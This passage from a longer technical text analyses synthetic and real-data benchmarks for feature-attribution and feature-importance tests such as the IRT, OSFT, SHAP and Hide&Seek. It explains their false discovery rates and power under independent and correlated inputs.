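The package's defaults come from genetics, and some may need changing here. According to the manual, Soneson's *Comparison and Visualization of Ranking and Assignment Methods*, iCOBRA ranks features by the absolute value of their scores by default, so researchers need to turn this off for a one-sided comparison. It draws points only for methods with adjusted p-values, at default thresholds of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. It can calculate adjusted p-values for the IRT with Benjamini–Hochberg. The OSFT has no p-values, but a researcher can instead enter the smallest $\alpha$ at which the test would select each feature, which produces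 the same lists as the test itself.

iCOBRA also expects one table with a row per feature. Entering the features of all inputs as separate rows would give the pooled FDR, so it is better to run the package on each input and average the results. Without averaging, a point can miss its promise by chance. *msqrob2TMT*, a comparison of methods for measuring proteins, marks the proportion observed at a promised FDR of 5% and treats only a very large gap as a sign of poor control.

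## A benchmark worked through with independent inputs

Burns and colleagues use independent inputs in half of their synthetic benchmark. The design of that half is simple enough that readers can work out on paper which features a method could find, and check the published rates against the result.

### The inputs and the two models

Each feature comes from $N(4,1)$, a normal distribution with mean 4 and variance 1, with probability 0.3, and otherwise from $N(0,1)$, which is also the replacement distribution $Q$. A feature from $N(0,1)$ has the same distribution as its redraws, so it is null whatever value it takes. Burns and colleagues chose such inputs because it is often infeasible to determine exactly when their null hypothesis is true.

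The first explained model has 100 features arranged in 50 pairs. Feature $i$ belongs with feature $i+50$, and the output is

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{50}w_i\,\mathbf 1\big[\,|x_i|\ge3\ \text{and}\ |x_{i+50}|\ge3\,\big].$$

A pair adds its weight $w_i$ to the output only if both values are at least 3 in absolute value. Each weight is 0.5 plus a random amount that averages 1. A feature is important if it came from $N(4,1)$ and its partner is at least 3 in absolute value, since otherwise the feature cannot affect the output. When the paper states this rule for the second feature of each pair, it leaves out the absolute value, but this hardly matters because values below −3 are very rare.

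This threshold model's output changes only in jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and gradient methods cannot explain it. Burns and colleagues compared the IRT and the OSFT with LIME, SHAP and L2X.

The second model is a two-layer neural network with 25 inputs. They trained it to predict $\sum_i|x_i|$ until its test error was close to zero, and assumed it had learned which features matter. With this model, they could also compare saliency, DeepLIFT and gradient times input. A feature is important here if it came from $N(4,1)$. The network uses every feature equally, so the ground truth depends only on which values are unusual under $Q$.

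In both models, important features that affect the output almost always raise it. One-sided and two-sided rankings can therefore share the same ground truth.

### The published results

Burns and colleagues averaged their FDR-power curves over 10 runs with 100 inputs each. On the threshold model, both tests had more power than LIME, SHAP and L2X at the FDR levels of interest. On the network, the tests were only competitive with the best existing methods. These are the realised rates of the two tests at a promised FDR of $\alpha=0.2$:

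| Model | Test | One-sided FDR | One-sided TPR | Two-sided FDR | Two-sided TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | IRT | 0.002 | 0.393 | 0.002 | 0.392 |
| Threshold | OSFT | 0.006 | 0.836 | 0.006 | 0.833 |
| Network | IRT | 0.139 | 0.979 | 0.137 | 0.913 |
| Network | OSFT | 0.212 | 0.962 | 0.189 | 0.910 |

The IRT's TPR on the threshold model is only 0.39, even though its curve lies above the others. The curves plot power against the realised FDR, which is only 0.002 in this row, so the test could have returned much longer lists before reaching an FDR of 0.2.

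### What the threshold model allows a test to find

Burns and colleagues do not report the calculations that follow, but all of them use the distributions and models described in their paper.

The base rate comes first. A value from $N(4,1)$ is at least 3 in size with probability 0.841, and a value from $N(0,1)$ with probability 0.0027. A feature's partner therefore reaches the threshold with probability

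$$0.3\times0.841+0.7\times0.0027\approx0.254.$$

The feature itself must also come from $N(4,1)$, so the base rate is $0.3\times0.254$, or about 0.076. Inputs have between seven and eight important features on average, and selecting features at random gives an FDR of about 0.92.

Neither test can find some of the features that count as important in the ground truth. Suppose both values in a pair come from $N(4,1)$ and are 4.2 and 2.5. The pair adds nothing to the output because the second value is below the threshold. The second feature still counts as important, since it came from $N(4,1)$ and its partner reaches the threshold. The first feature counts as null because its partner does not.

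Redrawing the second feature does not reveal its importance. The output stays the same for 99.73% of redraws and rises for the rest, so the actual output is never unusually high. About 16% of values from $N(4,1)$ fall below 3, so either test can find at most about 84.1% of the important features. The OSFT's TPR of 0.836 is close to that limit.

The same reasoning explains why the realised FDR is so far below 0.2. Redrawing a null feature almost never lowers the output. The exception is a feature from $N(0,1)$ that has an absolute value of at least 3 and a partner that also reaches the threshold. The probability of this is $0.7\times0.0027\times0.254$, or about 0.0005, while the probability that a feature is both important and detectable is about 0.064. If a test selected every feature of both kinds, its FDR would be about 0.007, which is close to the OSFT's FDR of 0.006.

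### Why the randomization test found so much less

The IRT faces the same ceiling of 0.841 but reached only 0.393. The likely cause is the number of redraws, $K=100$.

When Benjamini–Hochberg is run on one input at a time at $\alpha=0.2$, the shortest non-empty list it can return has five features, all with the smallest possible p-value. An input has on average 6.4 important features that the test could detect. Each gets the smallest p-value only if none of its 100 redraws is at least 3 in size, which has probability $0.9973^{100} \approx 0.763$. The expected number of these features with the smallest p-value is therefore about 4.9, just under the minimum of five.

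The number of detectable features also varies a lot between inputs, because these features nearly always come in pairs. About 36% of inputs have two or fewer pairs in which both values reach the threshold. These inputs have at most four features that can lower the output when redrawn, so the IRT cannot select any. Allowing for this variation, the average TPR should be about 0.4, very close to the published figure.

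Running the procedure once on all 100 inputs of a run leads to a similar problem. There are 10,000 features, and at least 496 must have the smallest p-value for the procedure to select any. The expected number is about 494, including roughly four null features. A run that reaches this threshold finds about 64% of the important features, and a run that falls short finds none. Which runs reach it would depend only on chance. If six of the ten did, the average TPR would be about 0.39.

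Either reading therefore fits the IRT's result, but only pooling fits the OSFT's. At $\alpha=0.2$, the OSFT also needs at least five features for a non-empty list. If Burns and colleagues had made a separate list for each input, the list would have been empty for the same 36% of inputs, and the OSFT's average TPR could not have exceeded about 0.64. It reached 0.836, so they probably pooled the features of many inputs, at least for this test.

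The paper states that other reasonable values of $\alpha$, such as 0.05, give qualitatively similar results, which is hard to reconcile with this row of the table. At $\alpha=0.05$ and $K=100$, the IRT would need 20 features at the smallest p-value for a single input, or 1,981 for a pool of 100 inputs. It would find almost nothing unless $K$ were also larger.

#### How many redraws would be enough

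A slightly larger $K$ can make matters worse. *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* (2026) shows that a random permutation test can lose power as the number of permutations grows, because the number of extreme results the test allows changes only in whole steps. The IRT has the same problem when it runs on one input at a time. From $K=99$ to $K=123$, the shortest possible list stays at five features, but the chance that a detectable feature gets the smallest p-value falls from 0.765 to 0.717 because each extra redraw could land beyond 3. At $K=124$, the minimum falls to four features, and inputs with two complete pairs can produce a list.

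A much larger $K$ solves the problem. With 1,000 redraws, an average of 2.7 land beyond 3, so a detectable feature gets a p-value of about 0.004. In a pool of 100 inputs with around 640 detectable features, the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold is about 0.013. The IRT should then find nearly all of these features and match the OSFT, so the gap between the two tests in the table is mostly due to the choice of $K$.

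This would take 100,000 runs of the model per input instead of 10,000. Most of these runs would be wasted on features that show no evidence of importance, since for about 93 of the 100 features no redraw ever lowers the output. *Multiple testing with anytime-valid Monte Carlo p-values* (2024) describes p-values that remain valid when a researcher stops early based on the results so far, provided that the multiple-testing procedure controls errors under any dependence between p-values, as Benjamini–Yekutieli does. A researcher could then abandon most features after a few redraws and use the remaining redraws on the promising ones.

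### What to expect on the network

The network is an easier case. Its base rate is 0.3, so random selection has an FDR of 0.7, and inputs have 7.5 important features on average. If the network has learned $\sum_i|x_i|$ exactly, redrawing feature $i$ changes the output by $|\tilde x_i|-|x_i|$, whatever the other features are. These differences are independent, as the OSFT's guarantee requires.

A pool of 100 inputs has about 750 important features and 1,750 null ones. At a threshold of about 1.06, the OSFT should select 96% of the important features and 10% of the null ones, or about 720 and 180. This gives an FDR of 0.2 and a TPR of 0.96. Burns and colleagues measured 0.212 and 0.962. The average FDR over ten runs has a standard error of roughly 0.007, so an excess of 0.012 is weak evidence that the OSFT fails to keep the FDR at or below 0.2 here.

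The IRT compares each feature with 100 redraws instead of one, so it is less likely to miss an important feature because of a single large redraw. Its cut-off is a p-value of roughly 0.06 or 0.07, which corresponds to a value of about 1.8 or 1.9. Around 98% of values from $N(4,1)$ exceed this, consistent with the measured TPR of 0.979.

The two-sided versions of both tests have less power because they measure distance from a centre that is itself a random redraw. Suppose an important feature has the value 3 and the redraw used as the centre has the value 1.8. The actual value is 1.2 from the centre, but any redraw smaller than 0.6 in size is farther away. About 45% of redraws from $N(0,1)$ are that small, so the actual value does not stand out. This hardly ever happens in the threshold model, because 99.73% of redraws fall short of the threshold and the centre is nearly always the output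 without the pair's weight. Switching to the two-sided version therefore lowered the OSFT's TPR only from 0.836 to 0.833 on that model, compared with a drop from 0.962 to 0.910 on the network.

#### Limits on the ranking methods

If the sweep applies one $k$ to every input, the existing methods make mistakes even with a perfect ranking, because the number of important features varies between inputs with a standard deviation of about 2.3. Selecting the top eight features from a perfect ranking gives an FDR of 0.15 and a TPR of 0.94. Selecting the top nine raises the FDR to 0.21, so the highest possible TPR at an FDR limit of 0.2 is 0.94. The tests can select more features for some inputs than for others, which helps to explain how the one-sided IRT reached a TPR of 0.979.

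Most of the ranking methods should come close to this limit. For the exact function $\sum_i|x_i|$, gradient times input and DeepLIFT with a reference of zeros both give each feature the score $|x_i|$. This ranking suits the task because important features are usually much larger in magnitude than null ones. Saliency gives every feature a score of 1 regardless of its value, so its ranking would be no better than chance. A trained network may have smaller derivatives near zero, where $|x_i|$ has a sharp corner, and saliency could then rank some null features at the bottom.

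### How SHAP's reference data change its ranking

SHAP fills in unknown features with reference data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists zeros, the average input and samples from the training data among the common choices. In this benchmark, the choice of reference data alone can determine whether SHAP ranks features well.

When SHAP replaces unknown features without regard to the known ones, its scores follow from a decomposition of $f$. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) writes the model as a sum of centred parts, one for each feature and each interaction. SHAP gives a feature its own part and an equal share of every interaction that involves it. The function $\sum_i|x_i|$ has no interactions, so the score is simply

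$$\phi_i=|x_i|-\mathbb E|X_i|,$$

where the expectation is over the reference data. If these are training inputs, the expectation is $0.3\times4.00+0.7\times0.80$, or about 1.76. If they come from $Q$, it is 0.80. Four example values show the effect:

| Feature | Value | Score, training inputs as reference | Score, $Q$ as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 0.1 | −1.66 | −0.70 |
| Null | 1.0 | −0.76 | 0.20 |
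| Important | 3.0 | 1.24 | 2.20 |
| Important | 4.0 | 2.24 | 3.20 |

A one-sided ranking is the same in both columns because subtracting a constant does not change the order, but a two-sided ranking changes. With training inputs as the reference, the null feature at 0.1 has an absolute score of 1.66 and ranks above the important feature at 3.0. This score is correct relative to an average training input, because a value near zero lowers the output. But the benchmark's ground truth is defined relative to $Q$, under which a value near zero is ordinary.

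With exact SHAP scores and a single score threshold for all inputs, the two-sided power at an FDR of 0.2 is about 0.72 when training inputs are the reference and 0.99 when $Q$ is. A top-k sweep would give lower power in both cases, but the difference between them would come from the same null features near zero.

#### The same problem in the threshold model

The threshold model does have interactions, and SHAP splits them equally between the two members of a pair. Let $w$ be the pair's weight. The scores then depend on how many of the two values reach the threshold:

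| Pair | Feature | Score, training inputs as reference | Score, $Q$ as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both values reach 3 | Either | $0.47w$ | $0.50w$ |
| One value reaches 3 | The one that does | $0.09w$ | $0.001w$ |
| One value reaches 3 | The one that does not | $-0.16w$ | $-0.001w$ |
| Neither value reaches 3 | Either | $-0.03w$ | about 0 |

With $Q$ as the reference, the first row is far above the others, and SHAP ranks nearly all the detectable features first. With training inputs, the gap is small enough for the weights to matter. An average input has about three complete pairs, in which both values reach 3, and 19 incomplete pairs, in which only one does. In a two-sided ranking, a complete pair with the lowest possible weight of 0.5 scores about 0.23. About seven of the incomplete pairs have weights large enough for the feature that fell short of 3 to score higher than this. About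 94% of the features that fall short in incomplete pairs are null.

These scores assume an exact calculation over all subsets of features, which is impossible with 100 features. According to the SHAP documentation, Kernel SHAP by default runs the model on $2d+2048$ altered inputs, where $d$ is the number of features. That is 2,248 for the threshold model, so estimation error could lower SHAP's power even with a suitable reference.

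#### What the default settings leave open

Burns and colleagues report only that they used the default settings for each method. This does not identify the reference data for SHAP, because the software requires users to provide their own. The documentation suggests the whole training set for small problems and a single reference value or a summary of the data for larger ones. SHAP's two-sided curves in this benchmark are hard to interpret without knowing which reference the researchers used. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2019), in *interpretability hypothesis testing*, published their code with instructions for the synthetic experiments, which is the natural place to check.

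Repeating the benchmark with today's defaults could also give different results. When older versions of Kernel SHAP could test only a small fraction of the possible subsets, they used a statistical criterion to decide how many features to keep. Since version 0.47.0, the default has been to keep ten. About one in ten of the network's inputs has more than ten important features. For those inputs, SHAP would now give at least one important feature a score of zero, the same as the null features it dropped.

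## What changes when inputs are correlated

A null feature that is correlated with an important one, called a proxy, can cause errors in several ways. A trained model may rely on the proxy, and some attribution methods give proxies credit by definition. Replacing one feature independently of the others may also create an input unlike anything in the data. Correlation lowers power too, because each feature varies less independently of the others. These problems have different remedies, but a benchmark that reports only the TPR and FDR at each level of correlation doesn't distinguish between them.

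### Proxies in the trained model

With correlated inputs, a model can predict very well while still using null features. Suppose the label equals $x_1$, and $x_2$ is a null feature whose correlation with $x_1$ is $\rho=0.9$. Both features have variance 1. Ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises the squares of its coefficients, gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ coefficients of 0.725 and 0.225 at a penalty of 0.1. Its mean squared error is 1.5% of the label's variance. With uncorrelated inputs, the same penalty gives coefficients of 0.909 and 0.

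If a trained model uses $x_2$ but the formula that generated the labels does not, an attribution method that gives $x_2$ some importance describes the model correctly. That importance still counts as a false discovery under a ground truth based on the labels. Running the method on both the formula and the trained model helps locate the cause. If the false discoveries disappear when the method is run on the formula, they came from the training.

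### Replacing one of several correlated features

Some methods measure a feature's importance by shuffling its values between rows. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) points out that this breaks the feature's relationship with the other features as well as with the label. SHAP does something similar when it uses marginal replacement, which fills in unknown features without regard to the known ones.

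At $\rho=0.9$, the difference $x_1-x_2$ has a standard deviation of 0.45 in the data but 1.41 after shuffling. About 34% of the shuffled inputs have a larger gap between the two features than 99.7% of real inputs do. The training data contain almost no information about how the model should behave there. Consider

$$f(x)=x_1+\max(0,\ |x_1-x_2|-1.5).$$

The second term is zero for 99.9% of real inputs, so it barely affects the test error. Shuffling $x_2$ makes the term positive for 29% of inputs, so $x_2$ appears important.

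Conditional replacement avoids this by drawing the new value from the feature's distribution given the other features, but it also moves the feature less. If $d$ normal features with variance 1 all have correlation $\rho$ with one another, the variance of one feature given the rest is

$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,[1+(d-1)\rho]}{1+(d-2)\rho}.$$

For 11 features with unit variance and pairwise correlation $\rho$, the variance of one feature given the other ten is 1 at $\rho=0$, 0.55 at $\rho=0.5$ and 0.11 at $\rho=0.9$. Redrawing a feature given the others therefore moves it about a third as far at $\rho=0.9$ as at $\rho=0$, and the output changes less too.

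When a model applies a threshold to a feature, correlation can remove almost all of the effect of redrawing that feature. With independent features, redrawing the switch feature $X_{11}$ in Syn4 to Syn6 changes its sign half the time. If $\rho=0.9$ and the other ten features average 1, the sign changes in only about 0.1% of redraws.

### Which attributions give proxies credit

The simplest test case is $f(x)=x_1$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are standard normal features with correlation $\rho$. Redrawing $x_2$ while keeping $x_1$ fixed never changes the output. The IRT and the OSFT redraw one feature at a time, so their results give no reason to select $x_2$, even though they use conditional replacement.

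Conditional SHAP gives a different answer because it also considers what $x_2$ reveals when $x_1$ is unknown. The expected outputs are

$$v(\varnothing)=0,\qquad v(\{1\})=x_1,\qquad v(\{2\})=\rho x_2,\qquad v(\{1,2\})=x_1.$$

If $x_2$ comes first, revealing it moves the expected output by $\rho x_2$. If it comes second, it adds nothing. The Shapley value averages the two orders, which gives

$$\phi_2=\frac{\rho x_2}{2},\qquad \phi_1=x_1-\frac{\rho x_2}{2}.$$

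Marginal SHAP sets $v(\{2\})=0$, so $\phi_2=0$ and $\phi_1=x_1$.

The proxy can even rank first. With $\rho=0.9$, $x_1=1$ and $x_2=1.5$, conditional SHAP gives 0.325 to $x_1$, which the model uses, and 0.675 to $x_2$, which it ignores. In a two-sided ranking, the proxy ranks first whenever $x_1$ lies between 0 and $\rho x_2$, which has probability $\arcsin(\rho)/\pi$. If only $x_1$ counts as important, selecting the top feature therefore has an FDR of 0.17 at $\rho=0.5$ and 0.36 at $\rho=0.9$. Better estimation cannot remove these errors, because they occur even with exact scores.

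*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) makes a similar comparison with a global measure, which divides the variance of the model's output among the features. The model was $f(x)=2x_1+x_3$, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.8. The exact conditional importance was 2.72 for $x_1$ and 1.28 for $x_2$, while the marginal values were 4 and 0. In 60 simulated datasets of 500 observations, the conditional method found $x_2$ significant every time. The marginal method found it significant in 5% of the datasets, the rate expected at a 95% confidence level for a feature with no importance.

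#### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers disagree about which of these answers an explanation should give, and often describe the choice as being "true to the model" or "true to the data". The argument for marginal attribution, which Gnasso credits to Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, is that it measures the effect of intervening on an input. Changing $x_2$ leaves the output unchanged, so its attribution should be zero. Someone checking whether a lending model uses an applicant's age needs marginal attribution, since conditional attribution could give age a high score just because it is correlated with income.

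The main objection to marginal attribution is that it depends on the model's output for combinations of features that don't occur. Conditional attribution is more suitable for someone who wants to know which measurements carry information about the prediction, and for that purpose $x_2$ is a useful stand-in if $x_1$ is missing. But conditional attribution requires estimating how the unknown features depend on every possible set of known ones.

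Gnasso thinks the two methods suit different questions and prefers the conditional one for questions about information. This is reasonable, but the paper also describes its result as "model-internal feature use". That description does not fit the example, in which a feature the model never uses has an importance of 1.28.

The choice of criterion determines which features are null in a benchmark. The feature $x_2$ is a false discovery if the criterion is whether $f$ uses it, but a correct find if the criterion is whether $x_2$ alone is informative about the output. Under a third possible criterion, whether $x_2$ adds information once the other features are known, it is null again.

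When all features are equally correlated, each is informative about every other, so none is null under the second criterion, which is a serious drawback. Benchmarks that measure how well a method explains $f$ should count unused proxies as null. Conditional SHAP will do badly on these benchmarks, but reports should attribute this to a difference in definition rather than to poor estimation.

Even under its own definition, conditional importance is hard to estimate when features are nearly identical. In Gnasso's simulations, 95% confidence intervals for $x_1$ contained the true value 92% of the time at $\rho=0$ but only 73% at $\rho=0.9$. For the feature correlated with $x_1$, coverage fell from 95% to 68%. Coverage did not improve with more data. Gnasso recommends treating features as one group when their correlation exceeds about 0.9. A benchmark can also count each group as a single discovery,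 which avoids penalising a method for choosing the wrong one of two near-copies.

### Varying the correlation on its own

A benchmark can isolate the effect of correlation by changing the correlation $\rho$ between features and keeping the rest of the task the same. The simplest way is to draw normal features with variance 1 at each $\rho$. For other distributions, the researcher can convert each correlated normal value to its percentile and then to the value at that percentile of the desired distribution. Both methods keep each feature's distribution the same at every $\rho$. Using the same random numbers at every $\rho$ also reduces chance differences between levels.

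Correlation can also change the strength of the signal. If the label depends on the sum of four features, the variance of that sum rises from 4 at $\rho=0$ to 14.8 at $\rho=0.9$. If the noise stays constant, the labels become easier to predict, which could hide a loss of power. Rescaling the sum or the noise keeps the signal-to-noise ratio constant.

Several patterns of correlation are useful because they create different numbers of proxies. The table compares them at $\rho=0.9$:

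| Pattern | Features correlated above 0.5 with a given feature | Its variance given all the others |
|---|---|---|
| Equal correlation among 11 features | 10 | 0.11 |
| Correlation $\rho^{\lvert i-j\rvert}$, feature far from either end | 12 | 0.10 |
| Separate blocks of five features | 4 | 0.12 |
| One planted proxy | 1 | 0.19 |

The first three patterns leave a feature almost the same freedom to vary, so differences between them are more likely to come from the number and position of the proxies. Position matters most in the second pattern. If the important features are next to each other, the only close proxies are the null features just outside the group, whereas scattered important features have close proxies on both sides.

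Tests based on a replacement distribution $Q$ need one more step, because they detect only features with unusual values. A researcher can first set the important features to unusual values and then draw the null features from their exact distribution given those values. The null hypothesis then holds for the null features.

Suppose the important feature has the value 4 and there is one proxy. The proxy will be around $4\rho$, which makes a value near 4 less surprising. On average, the important feature is $4\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ standard deviations from the centre of $Q$. This is 4 at $\rho=0$, 3.5 at $\rho=0.5$ and 1.7 at $\rho=0.9$. The correlation causes the loss of power, since the important feature's value and the model stay the same. The proxy's distribution does shift, though, so this design suits the tests better than a comparison of rankings.

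### The correlated half of the 2020 benchmark

Burns and colleagues used a different design. As in their independent benchmark, each feature came from $N(4,1)$ with probability 0.3. Otherwise it came from $N(m,1)$, where the centre $m$ depended on the features before it:

$$m=\sum_{j<i}\beta_jx_j,\qquad \beta_j\sim N\!\left(0,\tfrac1{16}\right).$$

The coefficients $\beta_j$ were the same for all inputs, and $N(m,1)$ was also the replacement distribution. The two explained models were again the threshold model with 100 features and the network with 25. At a promised FDR of 0.2, the tests achieved these rates:

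| Model | Test | One-sided FDR | One-sided TPR | Two-sided FDR | Two-sided TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | IRT | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Threshold | OSFT | 0.073 | 0.025 | 0.044 | 0.004 |
| Network | IRT | 0.129 | 0.716 | 0.130 | 0.641 |
| Network | OSFT | 0.142 | 0.611 | 0.143 | 0.605 |

With independent inputs, the one-sided TPRs on the network were 0.979 and 0.962. On the threshold model, the OSFT's TPR fell from 0.836 to 0.025. Burns and colleagues note this low power but do not explain it. They also report that, when they swept the cut-offs, both tests had more power than the existing methods on both models at the FDR levels of interest.

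#### How far the centres move

The centre accumulates from one feature to the next, so its size grows along the sequence. Let $M$ be the expected value of $m^2$ at feature $i$. The next centre is $m+\beta_ix_i$. Since $\beta_i$ averages zero and is independent of everything before it, only its variance adds to $M$. If 1/16 is that variance, then

$$M\leftarrow M+\frac{0.3\times17+0.7\,(1+M)}{16}=M+\frac{5.8+0.7M}{16}.$$

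$M$ starts at zero and reaches about 15 at feature 25, the network's last input, and about 570 at feature 100, the threshold model's last input. The root-mean-square size of the centre is therefore about 4 at feature 25 and 24 at feature 100. Rare sets of coefficients that produce very large centres dominate these averages. By a rough approximation, a typical centre at feature 100 is only 2 or 3 in size, which still matters because the important features are centred at 4 and the threshold is 3.

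The table shows the effect of the centre on both models. For the network, it gives the share of important features that the IRT would find at a p-value cut-off of 0.06, roughly the cut-off with independent inputs. The other columns concern features in the threshold model whose partners reach the threshold:

| Size of $m$ | Network: important features found | Threshold: redraws that reach 3 | Threshold: chance that none of 100 redraws does | Threshold: redraws that raise the output, per redraw that lowers it |
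|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 0.3% | 0.76 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 93% | 2% | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 67% | 16% | about 0 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 29% | 50% | about 0 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 6% | 84% | about 0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | about 0 | 99.9% | about 0 | 38 |

Once $|m|$ is well above 3, nearly every redraw reaches the threshold, so replacing an important feature rarely lowers the output. At $m=4$, the important and null distributions are identical. A feature from $N(4,1)$ still counts as important, but no test could distinguish it from a null feature.

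A small shift in the centres is enough to reduce the IRT's power to zero. With independent inputs and $K=100$, a pool of 100 inputs had about as many features with the smallest possible p-value as the IRT needed to select anything. A centre of size 1 reduces an important feature's chance of getting that p-value from 0.76 to 0.10. The TPR of exactly 0.000 also suggests that Burns and colleagues pooled the inputs for the IRT. If they had used a separate list for each of 1,000 inputs, some lists would probably have had enough features with the smallest p-value by chance.

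For the OSFT at $\alpha=0.2$, at most about one redraw can raise the output for every five that lower it. Features with centres of size 2 or more exceed this ratio, and for those with very large centres, almost all redraws raise the output.

The paper does not specify whether 1/16 is a variance or a standard deviation. If it were a standard deviation, $M$ would be only about 0.6 at feature 25 and 2.6 at feature 100. Most centres would be small, and the OSFT should have found most of the important features in the threshold model. The OSFT's TPR was only 0.025, which supports reading 1/16 as a variance.

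#### What the design measures

The correlated benchmark changes the correlation, the scale of the inputs, and the distance between important and null features, so its lower power cannot be attributed to correlation alone. It also contains weaker proxies than its name suggests, because each important value is drawn from $N(4,1)$ regardless of the earlier features and affects later features only through its coefficient.

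$Q$ is also not the distribution of a feature given all the others, because $m$ uses only the earlier features and the later ones contain information too. For the first of the 100 features, with a coefficient of 0.25, about 70 later null features each provide a noisy measurement of its value. Together they reduce its variance from 1 to about 0.19, but $Q$ redraws it with variance 1. This is mostly harmless in the network, because the output is close to a sum of separate terms. In the threshold model, a feature's partner may depend on the feature's actual value but not on the redrawn one, so the test's assumptions do not hold exactly.

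The tests are given the centre for every feature and input, while LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods are not. A null feature with a centre of 6 typically adds about 6 to $\sum_i|x_i|$, more than an important feature with a value of 4. Gradient times input ranks the null feature higher, which correctly reflects its contribution, but the benchmark counts this as an error. The tests' advantage with correlated inputs therefore comes at least partly from being given $Q$, which also defines the ground truth.

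### Equal correlation from 0 to 0.9

Ellinson and colleagues varied correlation more cleanly. They generated the 11 features of Syn1 to Syn6 from a normal distribution in which every feature had variance 1 and every pair had the same correlation $\rho$, which they raised from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. Their own method, Hide&Seek, trains one network to mask features and another to predict the label from the masked input. It had the highest average F1 score at every value of $\rho$.

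They also recorded how often each method selected the switch feature in Syn4 to Syn6. These are the shares at four values of $\rho$, from a single run on each dataset:

| $\rho$ | Hide&Seek | INVASE | REAL-x | L2X | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.998 | 0.547 | 1.000 | 0.577 | 0.179 | 0.813 |
| 0.3 | 0.999 | 0.561 | 1.000 | 0.547 | 0.285 | 0.815 |
| 0.6 | 1.000 | 0.747 | 1.000 | 0.563 | 0.372 | 0.841 |
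| 0.9 | 0.994 | 0.844 | 0.993 | 0.555 | 0.875 | 0.967 |

REAL-x is another method with separate selection and prediction networks. Single runs can be very noisy. For example, INVASE scored 0.547 at $\rho=0$, 0.059 at $\rho=0.1$, and 0.720 at $\rho=0.2$. But LIME's rise is too large and steady to be only noise, and it is surprising that a method would find an important feature more easily among highly correlated ones.

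Part of the reason may be that correlation between inputs changes the formulas' averages. In Syn4, the switch chooses between the product $X_1X_2$ and a sum of squares minus 4. Both average 0 when the features are independent, so the switch has no average effect. At $\rho=0.9$, the product averages 0.9 and the other formula still averages 0. The gap between the two formulas' averages also grows in Syn5, from about 0.05 to about 2.6, and in Syn6, from about 0.05 to about 1.7. A linear method can detect a switch much more easily when it has an average effect.

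The signal changes in the other datasets too. In Syn1, the variance of $X_1X_2$ rises from 1 to 1.81, and each feature becomes informative about the label by itself. In Syn2, the variance of $U$ rises from 8 to 27. The sweep therefore changes the difficulty of the task, even though the distribution of each feature stays the same. Each model was also retrained at every $\rho$, so the scores reflect changes both in what the models learned and in how well the methods explained them.

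Hide&Seek replaces features independently, which could in principle let its prediction network detect the altered inputs. Ellinson and colleagues also tried replacing features with knockoffs, which preserve more of the correlations between features. Independent replacement gave better results, both with independent inputs and across the correlation sweep. The theoretical advantage of knockoffs doesn't fully apply here, because the choice of which features to replace depends on the data.

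### Correlated features from real data

The table compares the results of Ellinson and colleagues' credit-card experiment with those for independent normal features. Each pair gives the TPR and FDR as percentages, with the independent inputs before the arrow and the credit data after it:

| Labels | Hide&Seek | INVASE | REAL-x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | 100/0 → 100/1 | 100/0 → 100/0 | 100/9 → 100/22 |
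| Syn2 | 100/0 → 67/26 | 100/0 → 100/0 | 100/4 → 49/13 |
| Syn3 | 99/0 → 100/0 | 91/0 → 98/0 | 82/1 → 63/11 |
| Syn4 | 99/4 → 87/34 | 90/4 → 58/31 | 98/15 → 63/35 |
| Syn5 | 97/3 → 96/28 | 83/1 → 80/28 | 88/9 → 79/41 |
| Syn6 | 98/4 → 87/39 | 90/9 → 73/31 | 91/4 → 48/38 |

The FDR rose to 28% or more for every method on the three datasets with a switch. On the other datasets, the results depended on the method and on which columns mattered. The columns were, in order, the credit limit, six monthly bills and three payments. In Syn2, the important features were four consecutive bills, with one null bill on either side, and Hide&Seek's power fell by a third. In Syn3, the important features were the last bill and the three payments, and Hide&Seek found them all.

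A likely explanation is Hide&Seek's penalty for selecting many features. If two monthly bills are nearly the same, it can drop one with little loss of accuracy. But INVASE also has this kind of penalty and made no errors on Syn2, so redundancy did not make the task impossible. The real inputs also differ from the normal ones in the shape of their distributions, so correlation may not explain the whole change.

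The Californian housing experiment included more of the older methods. SHAP had a TPR of 74% and an FDR of 26%, compared with 56% and 44% for LIME and 52% and 48% for L2X. Hide&Seek had a TPR of 97% and an FDR of 17%. The experiment had no version with independent inputs, so it cannot measure how much of the error comes from correlation.

### One planted proxy

Reyero Lobo and colleagues tested Semi-knockoffs on a design with a single important feature $X_l$ and a close copy of it:

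$$y=X_l+0.5\,\varepsilon_1,\qquad X_{l-1}=X_l+0.5\,\varepsilon_2,$$

where both noise terms were standard normal. The other 48 features had correlations of $0.6^{|i-j|}$. The correlation between the important feature and its proxy is 0.89, and only about 18% of the important feature's variance remains once all the others are known.

Semi-knockoffs with five random permutations per observation had the most power. The distilled conditional randomization test had little power. It first predicts the label from the other features, then tests whether $X_l$ explains what is left. Reyero Lobo and colleagues attribute the low power to the first step, which usually removed most of the signal. Several methods that measure how much accuracy is lost without a feature were again too conservative.

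The explained network had an $R^2$ of 0.581, or 0.567 with separate training and test data. The best possible value is 0.8, but a model that used only the proxy could reach 0.64, so we can't tell from the network's $R^2$ whether it relied on the important feature or the proxy. That ambiguity is acceptable for Semi-knockoffs, which test for a relationship with the label, but testing explanations of $f$ would require a formula or a better-trained network.

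The reported error is again the false positive rate, which barely rises when a method wrongly selects the proxy. A method that always selected the important feature and its proxy would have a false positive rate of 1/49, or 2%, but an FDR of 50%.

### Other designs for correlated features

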